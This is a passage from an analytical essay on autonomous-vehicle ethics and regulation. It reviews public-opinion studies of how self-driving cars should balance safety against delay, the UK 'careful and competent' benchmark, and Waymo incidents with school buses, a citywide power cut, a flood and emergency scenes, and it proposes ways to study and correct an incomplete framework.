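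Because of such differences, Chen and colleagues doubted that a universal framework is possible. Awad and colleagues were more hopeful and thought that the disagreements "may not be fatal". Both readings fit the data, because the clusters mostly prefer the same things but differ in how strongly they prefer them. Differences in strength can still cause disputes, since people who all want a car to be both safe and prompt, as nearly everyone does, can disagree about how fast it should pass a crossing.

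Two smaller findings are closer to everyday driving. People in all three clusters had a similar, weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally, so a rule that gave jaywalkers less protection might be more popular in Germany than in a poorer country.

The website's visitors chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries. Awad and colleagues also presented every outcome as certain, which they acknowledged was unrealistic. None of the website's pictures offered a choice like the one here, where the woman with the phone will probably stay where she is and protecting her would mainly delay other people by a few seconds.

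### Offering a third answer

The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected in 2020 that the Moral Machine forced people to discriminate. A visitor who thought that a victim's sex should make no difference still had to choose whether the car killed the man or the woman. According to Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?*, Bigman and Gray repeated the original method and also ran a version with a third option, treating both people equally. Most participants chose it. Even for age, where the Moral Machine had found one of its strongest preferences, 77.3% chose equal treatment in one study and 61.1% in another.

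Awad and colleagues thought the German ethics commission's ban on choosing victims by age clashed with public opinion. If Bigman and Gray are right, much of the clash came from how the question was asked on the website.

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, pointed out that "equal treatment" doesn't specify what a car should do. A car that ignores the victims' sex must still hit one of them. It could choose at random, alternate from one crash to the next, or stay on course. In November 2023 they gave 102 people nine dilemmas each, and the third option in each dilemma was one of these rules.

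Participants chose the impartial rule 68% of the time. They chose it in 90% of the choices between a man and a woman and 74% of those between a doctor and a homeless person, but only 41% of those between a child and an elderly person. Acceptance also varied with the form of the rule. It was 76% when the car stayed on course, 67% when the car chose at random and 61% when it alternated.

The majority for ignoring age disappeared once people had to accept a specific way of doing it. Paulo and his co-authors suggest that the wording may explain the difference from the earlier result. Their study had a small sample and was not an exact replication, so it can't show which figure is closer to public opinion. But it does show how a survey about principles can mislead, since people may support equal treatment in general and still dislike every program that would provide it.

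*Trust in Moral Machines* (Teychenié, Cloarec and Meyer-Waarden, 2026) later used the three clusters in an experiment with 300 people in each of the United States, Mexico and China. It measured how much people trusted the cars, not whom they wanted the cars to spare.

Even with a better set of answers, these studies would have another problem, because they are about crashes nobody can avoid. Veljko Dubljević, who studies moral judgment at North Carolina State University, says in AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions* that "accidents often stem from low-stakes decisions". Researchers have asked the public about such decisions much less often.

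### Red lines for a bus

In 2023 the British consultancy Reed Mobility surveyed more than 2,000 people and held two workshops about an imaginary self-driving bus service in a city. It was looking for "ethical red lines", meaning things that the public would not let such a vehicle do. The Rees Jeffreys Road Fund's *Self-driving but guided by people* lists four that had broad support:

- Roads should become safer once self-driving vehicles are on them.
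- The law should set clear rules for how the vehicles operate.
- No vehicle should take a risk in order to be quicker or cheaper.
- Every road user should get the same protection.

Taken literally, the ban on taking risks to save time would settle the whole trade-off in favour of safety and keep the bus at walking pace. People who supported this red line presumably meant that the bus shouldn't take unusual or unnecessary risks, but they may well have had different ideas of what is unusual.

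The demand for equal protection is just as open to interpretation. When the UK government asked for evidence on its safety principles in 2025, 85% of the 59 respondents who answered the question wanted a principle on equality and fairness. Many wanted every group of road users to become safer, not just road users on average. But a couple thought cars might have to behave differently around children to give them extra protection. Equal protection could mean leaving the same gap beside every pedestrian, or leaving more room for children so that their risk is closer to an adult's.

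Reed Mobility's two methods also produced different answers about traffic law. Workshop participants strongly suggested that the vehicles must always obey the rules. Survey respondents, who had to choose between breaking a rule and injuring someone, preferred to break the rule. These views may be compatible, because someone who says "always" may be thinking of red lights and speed limits, and may make an exception when asked about a case where someone would be injured.

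### Late for a meeting behind a cyclist

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked specialists about a trade-off in which time did count. They interviewed 18 people, 12 from universities and six from industry, mostly in the Netherlands, the United States and Britain. In their example, a self-driving car is taking a passenger to an important meeting and will arrive on time if it keeps its speed. It comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing to the other side of the road. The opposite lane is currently empty, but no safe passing zone is in sight.

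If the car had been doing 40 km/h, each kilometre behind the cyclist would add a minute and a half to the trip. That is far more than the few seconds at stake at a crossing, so the passenger has a stronger complaint.

The researchers sorted the experts' reasons into 13 categories. The experts consistently put safety first, but they were flexible about the traffic rule and weighed efficiency, comfort and public acceptance against one another. The researchers concluded that a car should be able to depart from the letter of the law, within limits, when obeying it would undermine important values.

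Other specialists who also put safety first would give different advice. Under D'Amato and colleagues' rules, the car would stay behind the cyclist unless the wording of the local code allowed it to pass, and the European expert group wouldn't let it cross the line to save time. Crossing the line gives the cyclist more room if the car overtakes, but the car's only reason to overtake is to save time.

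Suryana and colleagues recruited their experts through their own professional networks and referrals, so some of the agreement among them may reflect a shared outlook. The experts also spoke as specialists, and people who cycle to work might have a different view of how long the car should wait.

### Six workshops in Britain

The fullest study of what the public thinks about ordinary driving is the British Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). In six workshops, researchers asked what people understood by a "careful and competent" driver, the standard that the Automated Vehicles Act sets for self-driving cars. Drivers and non-drivers met separately in the city of Leicester, the smaller Scottish city of Stirling, and the area around Acle, a rural community in Norfolk. Altogether, 45 drivers and 39 non-drivers took part.

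Participants watched a video about self-driving cars, questioned an expert, looked at casualty statistics and discussed driving situations. They filled in a survey before and after the workshop. One question was whether "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for judging the safety of self-driving cars.

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Not sure | 44.8% | 16.7% |
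| No | 17.2% | 10.7% |

Most of the new supporters had probably been unsure, since the share who said no fell much less. The share of participants who agreed that "careful and competent" could be a single standard for humans and machines also rose, from about 55% to 89%.

Drivers and non-drivers still disagreed after the workshops about how good human driving is. Most drivers thought the majority of British drivers were careful and competent. None of the non-drivers in Leicester thought so, and some described impatient drivers and frequent crashes near their homes. The casualty statistics mainly reinforced what people already believed. Those who thought well of drivers considered the numbers low for the amount of driving people do, while those who didn't considered them high. A few rural non-drivers did change their minds, including one who realised how often crashes happened on the A47,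 a nearby main road.

This matters because the benchmark compares cars with people. If most drivers already meet the standard, a car that just meets it will drive much like the traffic people know. For a non-driver who feels unsafe in that traffic, the same standard has to mean better driving than that.

### Careful, but not too careful

Participants expected the cars to be very cautious. When the researchers described a crash, people rarely accepted any excuse and usually thought a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. Some rural drivers wanted the cars to "make no mistakes", although they recognised that mixed traffic could never be free of risk. One non-driver in Leicester argued that self-driving cars deserve some of the leniency people give human drivers, who don't all lose their licences after one accident.

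But participants also disliked cars that were too cautious. Rural drivers didn't want the cars to frustrate other road users, and worried that rigid rule-following could provoke people into driving dangerously. Rural non-drivers wanted the cars to react proportionately and not treat every bird as an emergency. In Stirling, non-drivers thought the cars should drive more slowly than humans but still join roundabouts without hesitating.

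These views are hard to reconcile with a simple ban on taking risks to save time. To keep traffic moving, a car that joins a roundabout decisively accepts a smaller gap than a timid one would. The participants seem to have wanted what most passengers want from a good driver, which is caution when there is a reason for it and no needless delay otherwise, but they disagreed about when caution was needed. Rural drivers would let a car cross road markings where a safe manoeuvre required it, while rural non-drivers wanted it to follow the Highway Code very closely except when avoiding an accident.

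The researchers didn't ask anyone to quantify these preferences. One exercise was about a journey to hospital, where urgency might have brought out the conflict between time and safety, but the report gives no separate results for it.

Participants agreed much more about who should set the standard. They saw this as the government's job, and nobody wanted companies to set their own standards or "mark their own homework". When asked which evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, more than twice as many as chose any other kind. This supports Himmelreich's view that people who disagree about the right answer can still agree on who has the authority to decide.

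### The top 5% or the average

Much of the rise in support came from clarifying what the benchmark meant, which makes the rise less impressive. Many people had first taken "careful and competent" to mean roughly average. Support grew after the researchers showed them a graph of driving quality that ran from dangerous to careful and competent, with the average driver below the benchmark. The researchers concluded that participants accepted the benchmark only once it was clearly above average.

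Participants disagreed widely about how skilled a "careful and competent" driver is. Some non-drivers in Stirling thought the standard should match the top 5% of drivers. Another said that half of all drivers were careful and competent, which makes the standard about average. One driver thought a 17-year-old who had just passed the test could meet it, and others suggested a driving instructor or someone taking an advanced driving test.

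The researchers recommended telling the public that only the very best drivers meet the benchmark, but the law is probably not that strict. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) describes "careful and competent" as the legal benchmark for safe human driving, and it applies to everyone with a licence. The standard is above average mainly because drunk, tired and distracted drivers lower the average, so a sober, attentive driver of ordinary skill may well meet it without being near the top 5%. Some of the 72.6% may therefore have approved a stricter standard than the one the government will apply.

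An earlier consultation showed similar confusion. In 2022 the government proposed that self-driving cars should be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and invited comments. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* (2024) reports that 56% of responses were in favour, 39% were against and 5% were neutral. There were only 66 responses, more than half of them from organisations, and officials classified them by reading open-ended comments. None of the opponents thought the standard was too strict. Some wanted a higher one, and others thought the proposal was weaker than the government intended.

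Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports a representative survey in which the consultancy DG Cities asked 1,000 people in Britain in December 2024 whether they would use a self-driving car. Only 36.8% would use one that was as safe as a competent and careful driver. The figure rose to 56.5% if the car was slightly safer and about 75% if it was much safer. These answers don't contradict the workshops, because people can find a standard reasonable without wanting to ride in a car that only just meets it. But the answers suggest that many people hope for safer cars than the standard requires.

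The survey also didn't ask people to accept a longer trip or a higher fare in exchange for a safer car. When DG Cities asked the same people for their top two priorities for British transport, 53% picked affordability and 37% picked road safety. Many of them also underestimated the danger. On average, they guessed that about 11,400 people had been killed or seriously injured on the roads in 2023, when the true figure was 29,711.

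### Agreeing on words

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein views this kind of agreement more favourably. In the 1990s he described "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people settle a practical matter without settling the deeper questions behind it. One of the two ways they can do this is to agree about a particular case for different reasons. Without discussing philosophy, three people might agree on how much a car should slow down for the woman with the phone, one because slowing down reduces expected harm, another because she has a right not to be endangered, and a third because the Highway Code advises it.

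People can also agree on an abstract phrase and leave its application open, as with "careful and competent". Constitutions often work like this. Citizens who disagree about what freedom of speech covers can still vote for a constitution that protects it, and courts work out the details over many years.

Agreeing on a standard without settling exactly what it means has several advantages. It let Parliament pass the Automated Vehicles Act without first deciding how fast a car should pass a bus stop. People who lose an argument about what the standard means can still support it and try again later. Its meaning can also become stricter as the cars improve, which workshop participants wanted. If Parliament had insisted on full agreement first, Britain might have no public standard, and companies would still have been choosing settings.

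However, agreeing only on the wording postpones the dispute, and someone eventually has to settle it. With a constitution, that is usually a court, which hears both sides and publishes its reasons. Under the draft UN guidance, the manufacturer makes the first choice between the top 5% and the average, and it has a commercial reason to prefer the reading that lets its cars drive faster. The public may not learn which one it chose until a car hurts somebody. People who thought they had been promised a car as good as the best drivers would then feel misled, even if the company had followed the law.

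So the British agreement succeeds as a decision about who should set the standard, but it is much weaker on how the cars should drive. Sunstein's other kind of agreement would be more useful for driving style, because an engineer needs a speed and a distance but doesn't need everyone to choose them for the same reason. The British workshops began by asking what the phrase meant. Starting from particular situations might reveal more agreement than discussing words like "careful", or it might show that the disagreement is real.

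### Asking people to choose a speed

A study could test this by showing people the crossing and asking how the car should drive. Researchers would recruit a representative sample, with enough non-drivers and cyclists to compare with drivers. In a video or simulator, each participant would see the car approach the woman with the phone at 30, 20 or 10 km/h, or stop for her. Driving the last 30 metres at 10 km/h instead of 30 adds about seven seconds. Participants would also see an estimate of how many people each setting would injure across a city in a year, since hardly anyone can judge a risk of one in a million.

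Each participant would judge the same approach from the pavement, the back seat and the car behind, because people in the social dilemma study approved of cars that they didn't want to buy. Participants would mark every speed they found acceptable as well as their favourite, because a regulator needs a setting that most people would accept. They would also rank the speeds, which would show whether the circular majorities behind Arrow's theorem occur or whether most people prefer speeds close to their favourite.

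The researchers could test the phrase "careful and competent driver" by asking a random half of the sample which speeds such a driver would choose, and the other half only which speeds they would accept. If the first group's answers varied as much as the second's, the phrase would be doing little to produce agreement. Some participants could then discuss the problem in small groups and answer again, without a graph showing where the standard lies.

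The sample would have to be much larger than the one in the workshops, which had 45 drivers and 39 non-drivers. Even if the researchers had picked everyone at random, a difference between groups of that size would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. With 1,000 people in each group, it would be about four points.

If most drivers and non-drivers accepted 20 km/h, a regulator could adopt it without needing them to agree on deeper principles. If non-drivers insisted on 10 km/h and drivers on 30 km/h, a legislature would have to choose between them openly, as the Welsh parliament did with its speed limit. The answers people give in a simulator may change once they have lived with the cars. If a robotaxi company ran its cars at two levels of caution, researchers could also ask passengers and pedestrians after each encounter whether the car had been too cautious or not cautious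 enough.

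## Whether a framework can cover situations nobody foresaw

If a legislature set a speed for passing someone at a crossing, the rule would cover only crossings. Van Praat expected traffic to keep producing events nobody had imagined, and Hart and McDowell gave reasons to think that any written code leaves some cases unsettled. In practice, it matters how often that happens and whether people can then repair the framework. Four kinds of incident involving Waymo's cars in 2025 and 2026 give some evidence on both points.

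### Driving past a school bus

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, the car set off while a student was crossing the street.

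The software had usually detected the bus. Waymo explained the error in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety agency. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, an update changed how the software predicted what other road users intended. After that, a car waiting for a bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road. The software was putting the bus's progress ahead of children's safety, which the law already forbade.

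Waymo found the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November so that they would no longer prioritize keeping out of the way over staying stopped. The company knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. Texas authorities asked it to suspend service in school districts. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined because it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

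The violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and it sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the software fix was adequate, since most of the violations had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*.

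### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off its traffic lights. California drivers have to treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, and Waymo had programmed its cars to do so. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some waiting cars added to the congestion.

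This can happen quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the remote team can answer ten requests a minute and normally receives five. If a power cut raises the number received to fifteen, the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes half an hour to reach the front of the queue. Each request may be sensible on its own, since a short wait gives a little more certainty, but harm results when hundreds of cars send requests at the same time.

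Waymo paused its service and told its cars to park. It then began sending them information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", and promised to revise its emergency plans. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

### Into the water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and kept driving. The flood washed it into Salado Creek, as Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports.

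Waymo tightened its operating limits the same day. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the recall in May. Waymo told AJC (2026) that a storm in Atlanta later that month flooded streets before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory. One passenger said her taxi got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church parking lot.

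Any driving instructor would tell a pupil to stay out of deep water. It is harder to decide what probability of the water being too deep should make a car stop. This decision has the same form as the one about the woman with the phone. A car that stopped for every large puddle would be useless in the rain, and stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind. Waymo's temporary answer was to withdraw its cars from some roads in bad weather, which made the service less usable.

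### An ambulance in Austin

In the early hours of 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 others in downtown Austin. At a city hearing covered by The Austin Chronicle, an ambulance commander said a Waymo had stopped in the middle of a street and blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route. A police officer got in and drove the car out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). The blockage didn't significantly hinder the response, according to The Texas Tribune's *Questions about self-driving cars amplify after one blocked an ambulance* (2026), but other crews had similar trouble. In a letter to developers on 8 July, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of driverless cars entering emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flares, smoke and flashing lights.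 It pointed out that human drivers who impede emergency crews face fines and even jail.

California had already adopted new regulations in April. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Local officials can also declare an area off limits, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars out of it. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas has introduced licensing and now requires emergency response plans.

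### Wrong answers and missing answers

| Incident | What drivers were already expected to do | What went wrong | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | Stay stopped while the lights flash | Software ranked two aims wrongly; later a remote worker gave a wrong answer | Update and recall, then a federal inquiry |
| Power cut | Treat dark lights as all-way stops and keep junctions clear | More requests for confirmation than staff could answer | Update and new emergency plans |
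| Flood | Stay out of deep water | Software detected the water but didn't stop the car | Tighter operating limits and recall |
| Emergency crews | Give way and keep clear | Cars failed to recognise scenes or stopped in the way | New state rules and a federal warning |

In three of these cases, people already knew what the car should have done, but the company failed to make the car do it. Better moral guidance wouldn't have helped. NHTSA took this view of the emergency scenes, calling the failure a "functional insufficiency" and refusing to call the scenes "edge cases".

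It can be hard to tell a failure of perception from a wrong priority. In May 2026, seven Waymos near San Francisco drove between cones into freeway lanes where people were working. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Better sensors would correct the failure to recognise the zone but could leave the wrong priority in place.

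The power cut comes closest to a gap in the guidance. The law covers dark signals and blocked junctions, but no public rule specified how long a car may hold up other people while it waits for confirmation, or whether that limit changes when the whole fleet is requesting it. Still, some people had foreseen the situation. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, writes that he and Matt Wansley had called for emergency planning that allowed for lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff. In late 2024, a federal advisory committee had recommended "break-the-glass plans" for emergencies.

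People could have imagined all four cases. The cases can't refute van Praat's claim that events beyond human imagination will come, but they suggest that the most common problem so far has been situations that people had imagined and companies hadn't prepared for well enough. Hindsight probably makes the framework look a little better than it is, since almost anything looks foreseeable once it has happened.

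### Keeping an incomplete framework working

Several safeguards limit the damage when neither the rules nor the software can handle a situation well. One is to set operating limits, as in the flood. A car that gets into trouble anyway can come to a stable stop, which engineers call a minimal risk condition, or ask a remote worker for advice.

The quality of remote advice depends on the person giving it. After an investigation of the companies, Senator Edward Markey told NHTSA that their standards and qualifications for remote staff "vary widely" (Markey (2026)). In the January school-bus case, the car stopped correctly and sent the right question to a remote worker, who answered it incorrectly. California now sets training and qualification requirements for this work.

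Other measures help people revise the framework afterwards. A federal order requires companies to report certain crashes. When a Waymo hit the child in Santa Monica, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). Crash reports leave out many of the incidents described here because nothing collided, so California's new regulations also require reports of hard braking and immobilised cars. Austin's schools could document the violations because their buses carry cameras that film passing cars.

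A recall commits a company to a stated remedy and lets regulators check whether it worked. If the fault is in the software, nobody has to take the car to a garage. Regular review is meant to catch problems that no single incident reveals. California companies must update their plans for dealing with emergency crews every year, the British government must report annually on how self-driving cars perform, and the UN rules require manufacturers to keep monitoring their cars after launch.

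### When stopping is the danger

Stopping is not always a safe default for a car that can't interpret a situation. If it were, Hart's problem of the unforeseen case would be much less serious. The San Francisco cars stopped as a precaution, and after the power cut Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block streets in an earthquake, flood or fire. Koopman counts this among the "risk hot spots" that average crash rates can hide, because the car lowers its own risk by imposing risk on others.

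The prices used earlier for the woman with the phone apply here too. Suppose a car in a situation its software can't handle can either stop in a traffic lane or creep 60 metres to a side street. Stopping would hold up twenty people for ten minutes each, which costs about $73 at the official American value of time. If hitting somebody costs $1 million on average, creeping to the side street is better unless the chance of hitting somebody on the way is greater than about one in 14,000. The case for moving is stronger if the stopped car might block an ambulance. Somebody has to choose how much risk the car may take to get out of the way, so the fallback involves the same trade-off as the rest of the driving.

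Smith wants SAE International to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. In his view, a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for remote help, where a human driver would not pause, should arguably count as level 3 rather than level 4. This would remove an incentive to treat any stop as a success. The standard would still need to specify what a car should do when there is nowhere good to stop.

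California's new two-minute rule depends on the cars receiving the order to leave. The San Francisco power cut also knocked out cellular networks. If cars lose contact with the company in a disaster, they will have to get out of the way without being told.

### Asking the person in the car

Van Praat proposed that a car should hand difficult situations to a human in good time. Experiments show how long a handover can take. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a motorway simulator to take back control when they felt ready. The slowest took 25.7 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 350 metres. People respond faster in an emergency. A 2019 review of 129 studies, led by Bo Zhang, found an average of just under three seconds. But drivers can take the wheel before they are able to steer well. In 2014, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers'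 steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle down.

These delays matter most when a moving car has to hand over control suddenly, and much less once the car has stopped. A passenger reading a book in a car stopped beside a school bus could take half a minute to answer the question about the bus's lights without endangering anyone, and would have had a better view than the worker in Michigan.

But often nobody is in the car. The Waymo that passed the bus on 12 January was empty, and so was the one in San Antonio. When there are passengers, they may be children, drunk or unable to drive, and driverless taxis are useful partly because they serve such people. In Austin, a police officer at the scene finally helped, and California now requires companies to give emergency crews access to manual controls.

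### Scoring the reasons

Another approach is to give the car something closer to a driver's judgment about when to depart from a rule. In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) built a program that monitors a car's ordinary planning software. The program is based on meaningful human control, the idea that an automated system must respond to the reasons of the people it affects.

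The researchers tested it with a car that comes up behind a slow cyclist on a narrow road. The car must cross into the oncoming lane to overtake, which the rules forbid. The program gives three parties a score from 0 to 1 for how well the car's driving fits their reasons:

- The policymaker wants the car to obey the rules. The score is 1 while the car is on its own side of the road and falls as it moves further across the line.
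- The cyclist wants to be safe and comfortable. The score falls if the car comes within eight metres, and falls further once it has spent more than five seconds that close.
- The driver, meaning the person riding in the car, wants to arrive soon. The score falls once the car has spent more than ten seconds within twelve metres of the cyclist.

Past each limit, the score declines exponentially. The driver's score, for example, is

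*R* = e^(−0.2(*t* − 10)),

where *t* is the number of seconds spent close behind the cyclist. If any party's score drops below 0.7, the program tells the planner to look for another path. The planner may then temporarily reduce the penalty for entering the forbidden lane.

Without the supervising program, the simulated car stayed behind the cyclist, speeding up and slowing down, and reached its goal in 35 seconds. The driver's score fell to zero, and the cyclist's also declined. With the program, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after about 11.5 seconds. The planner found a path around the cyclist, and the car reached the goal in 18 seconds. The cyclist's and policymaker's scores dipped during the manoeuvre, and then all three scores returned to 1.

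This makes the conflict visible, and an engineer could tell an inspector which reason had prompted the change. But the choice of one constant still determines how much lawbreaking counts as tolerable. At the researchers' settings, a car can be about 1.8 metres over the line before the policymaker's score falls below 0.7. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the program detects conflicts between reasons without resolving them, and that a threshold misses much of what drivers consider, such as whether they can see far enough over a hill. They tested the program only in simulation, in one scenario.

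The method also accounts only for reasons that somebody has already listed. If an ambulance came up behind the car, none of the three scores would include the patient. If a stopped school bus replaced the cyclist and the settings stayed the same, then after about twelve seconds the passenger's impatience would prompt the planner to look for a way past. Waymo's cars did something uncomfortably similar in Austin, where a legitimate reason to move outweighed a much stronger reason to wait. The method might work well for double yellow lines if designers also specified that no amount of delay can relax certain rules, including those about school buses.

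### Learning on the public

A pessimist can object that if people correct the framework only after something has gone wrong, everyone on the street is a test subject. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes someone who has written a book on driverless cars, who compares them to a new drug and thinks regulators would have halted a drug trial after so many deaths. Schneier contrasts this with a neurosurgeon who argues for expanding their use quickly, because doctors also end a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical.

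The comparison with medicine supports both sides. When patients die in a drug trial, investigators compare their death rate with that of patients who didn't get the drug before deciding whether to stop. By that standard, Waymo's low crash rates are a reason to continue. But trial patients have consented, unlike the children in Austin, and an independent board usually monitors the results and can recommend stopping. When Texas authorities asked Waymo for a suspension, the company itself decided that its cars were safe enough.

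Waiting until the cars have nothing left to learn isn't possible either. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that proving reliability by test driving could take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. They concluded that regulations should be designed from the start to adapt.

Traffic law for human drivers grew in the same way. Britain abolished its speed limit for cars in 1930. After more than 7,300 people died on the roads in 1934, it introduced a 30 mph limit in built-up areas and a compulsory driving test the following year. It didn't set a legal alcohol limit for drivers until 1967. Britain still had a framework for driving in 1930, although it was incomplete. This history doesn't excuse the deaths, since many of those people might have lived if Parliament had acted sooner.

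Companies can correct software much faster than a country can retrain its drivers. Waymo took twelve days to install the school-bus fix in every affected car. But updates can also spread faults quickly. The original school-bus fault reached the fleet through an update, whereas a new driver who misunderstands a rule endangers only the people near one car.

The objection is therefore strongest where a company could have tested for the problem beforehand, as it could have with school buses, floods and ambulances. In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) proposes that federal standards require manufacturers to demonstrate what their cars do when ordinary rules conflict with emergency directions, or when the software's confidence drops. He also wants a plain-language "safety contract" that tells the public how the cars behave in these situations. Tests like these would leave the public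 exposed mainly to surprises that no test could have included. An outside authority that can suspend a company's permits, as California suspended Cruise's in October 2023, can also provide some of the protection of a trial's monitoring board.

### What the record would have to show

A public register could show whether cars will eventually stop meeting situations nobody foresaw, which a few incidents can't show. Independent investigators would need to record every serious incident, including those without a crash, and ask whether the guidance or the engineering had failed. To avoid hindsight, they could describe each situation to a panel of drivers, pedestrians and cyclists without revealing what happened next, and ask what the car should have done. They would attribute the failure to the engineering if nearly everyone agreed, and to a gap in the framework if the panel split.

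Investigators could also use the register to estimate how often new kinds of incident occur. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of incidents. If 40 of 400 incidents were the only one of their kind, the chance would be about 10%. If the register later held 1,000 incidents and ten were unique, the chance would fall to about 1%. Investigators would have to fix their categories in advance, because a fine enough classification makes every incident unique. They would also have to repeat the estimate when cars entered new cities or received major updates.

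Van Praat would have the stronger argument if new kinds of incident kept occurring at the same rate per mile and panels often disagreed about them. If new kinds became rare and panels mostly agreed, an incomplete framework would still work.

Corrections also have to last. The register should show how long each correction took and whether the same failure came back. Waymo restricted its cars within a day in response to flooding, but another one got stuck in a flood in Atlanta a month later. San Francisco's fire chief was already complaining about how the cars behaved around emergency crews in August 2023, almost three years before NHTSA told the industry to fix the problem.
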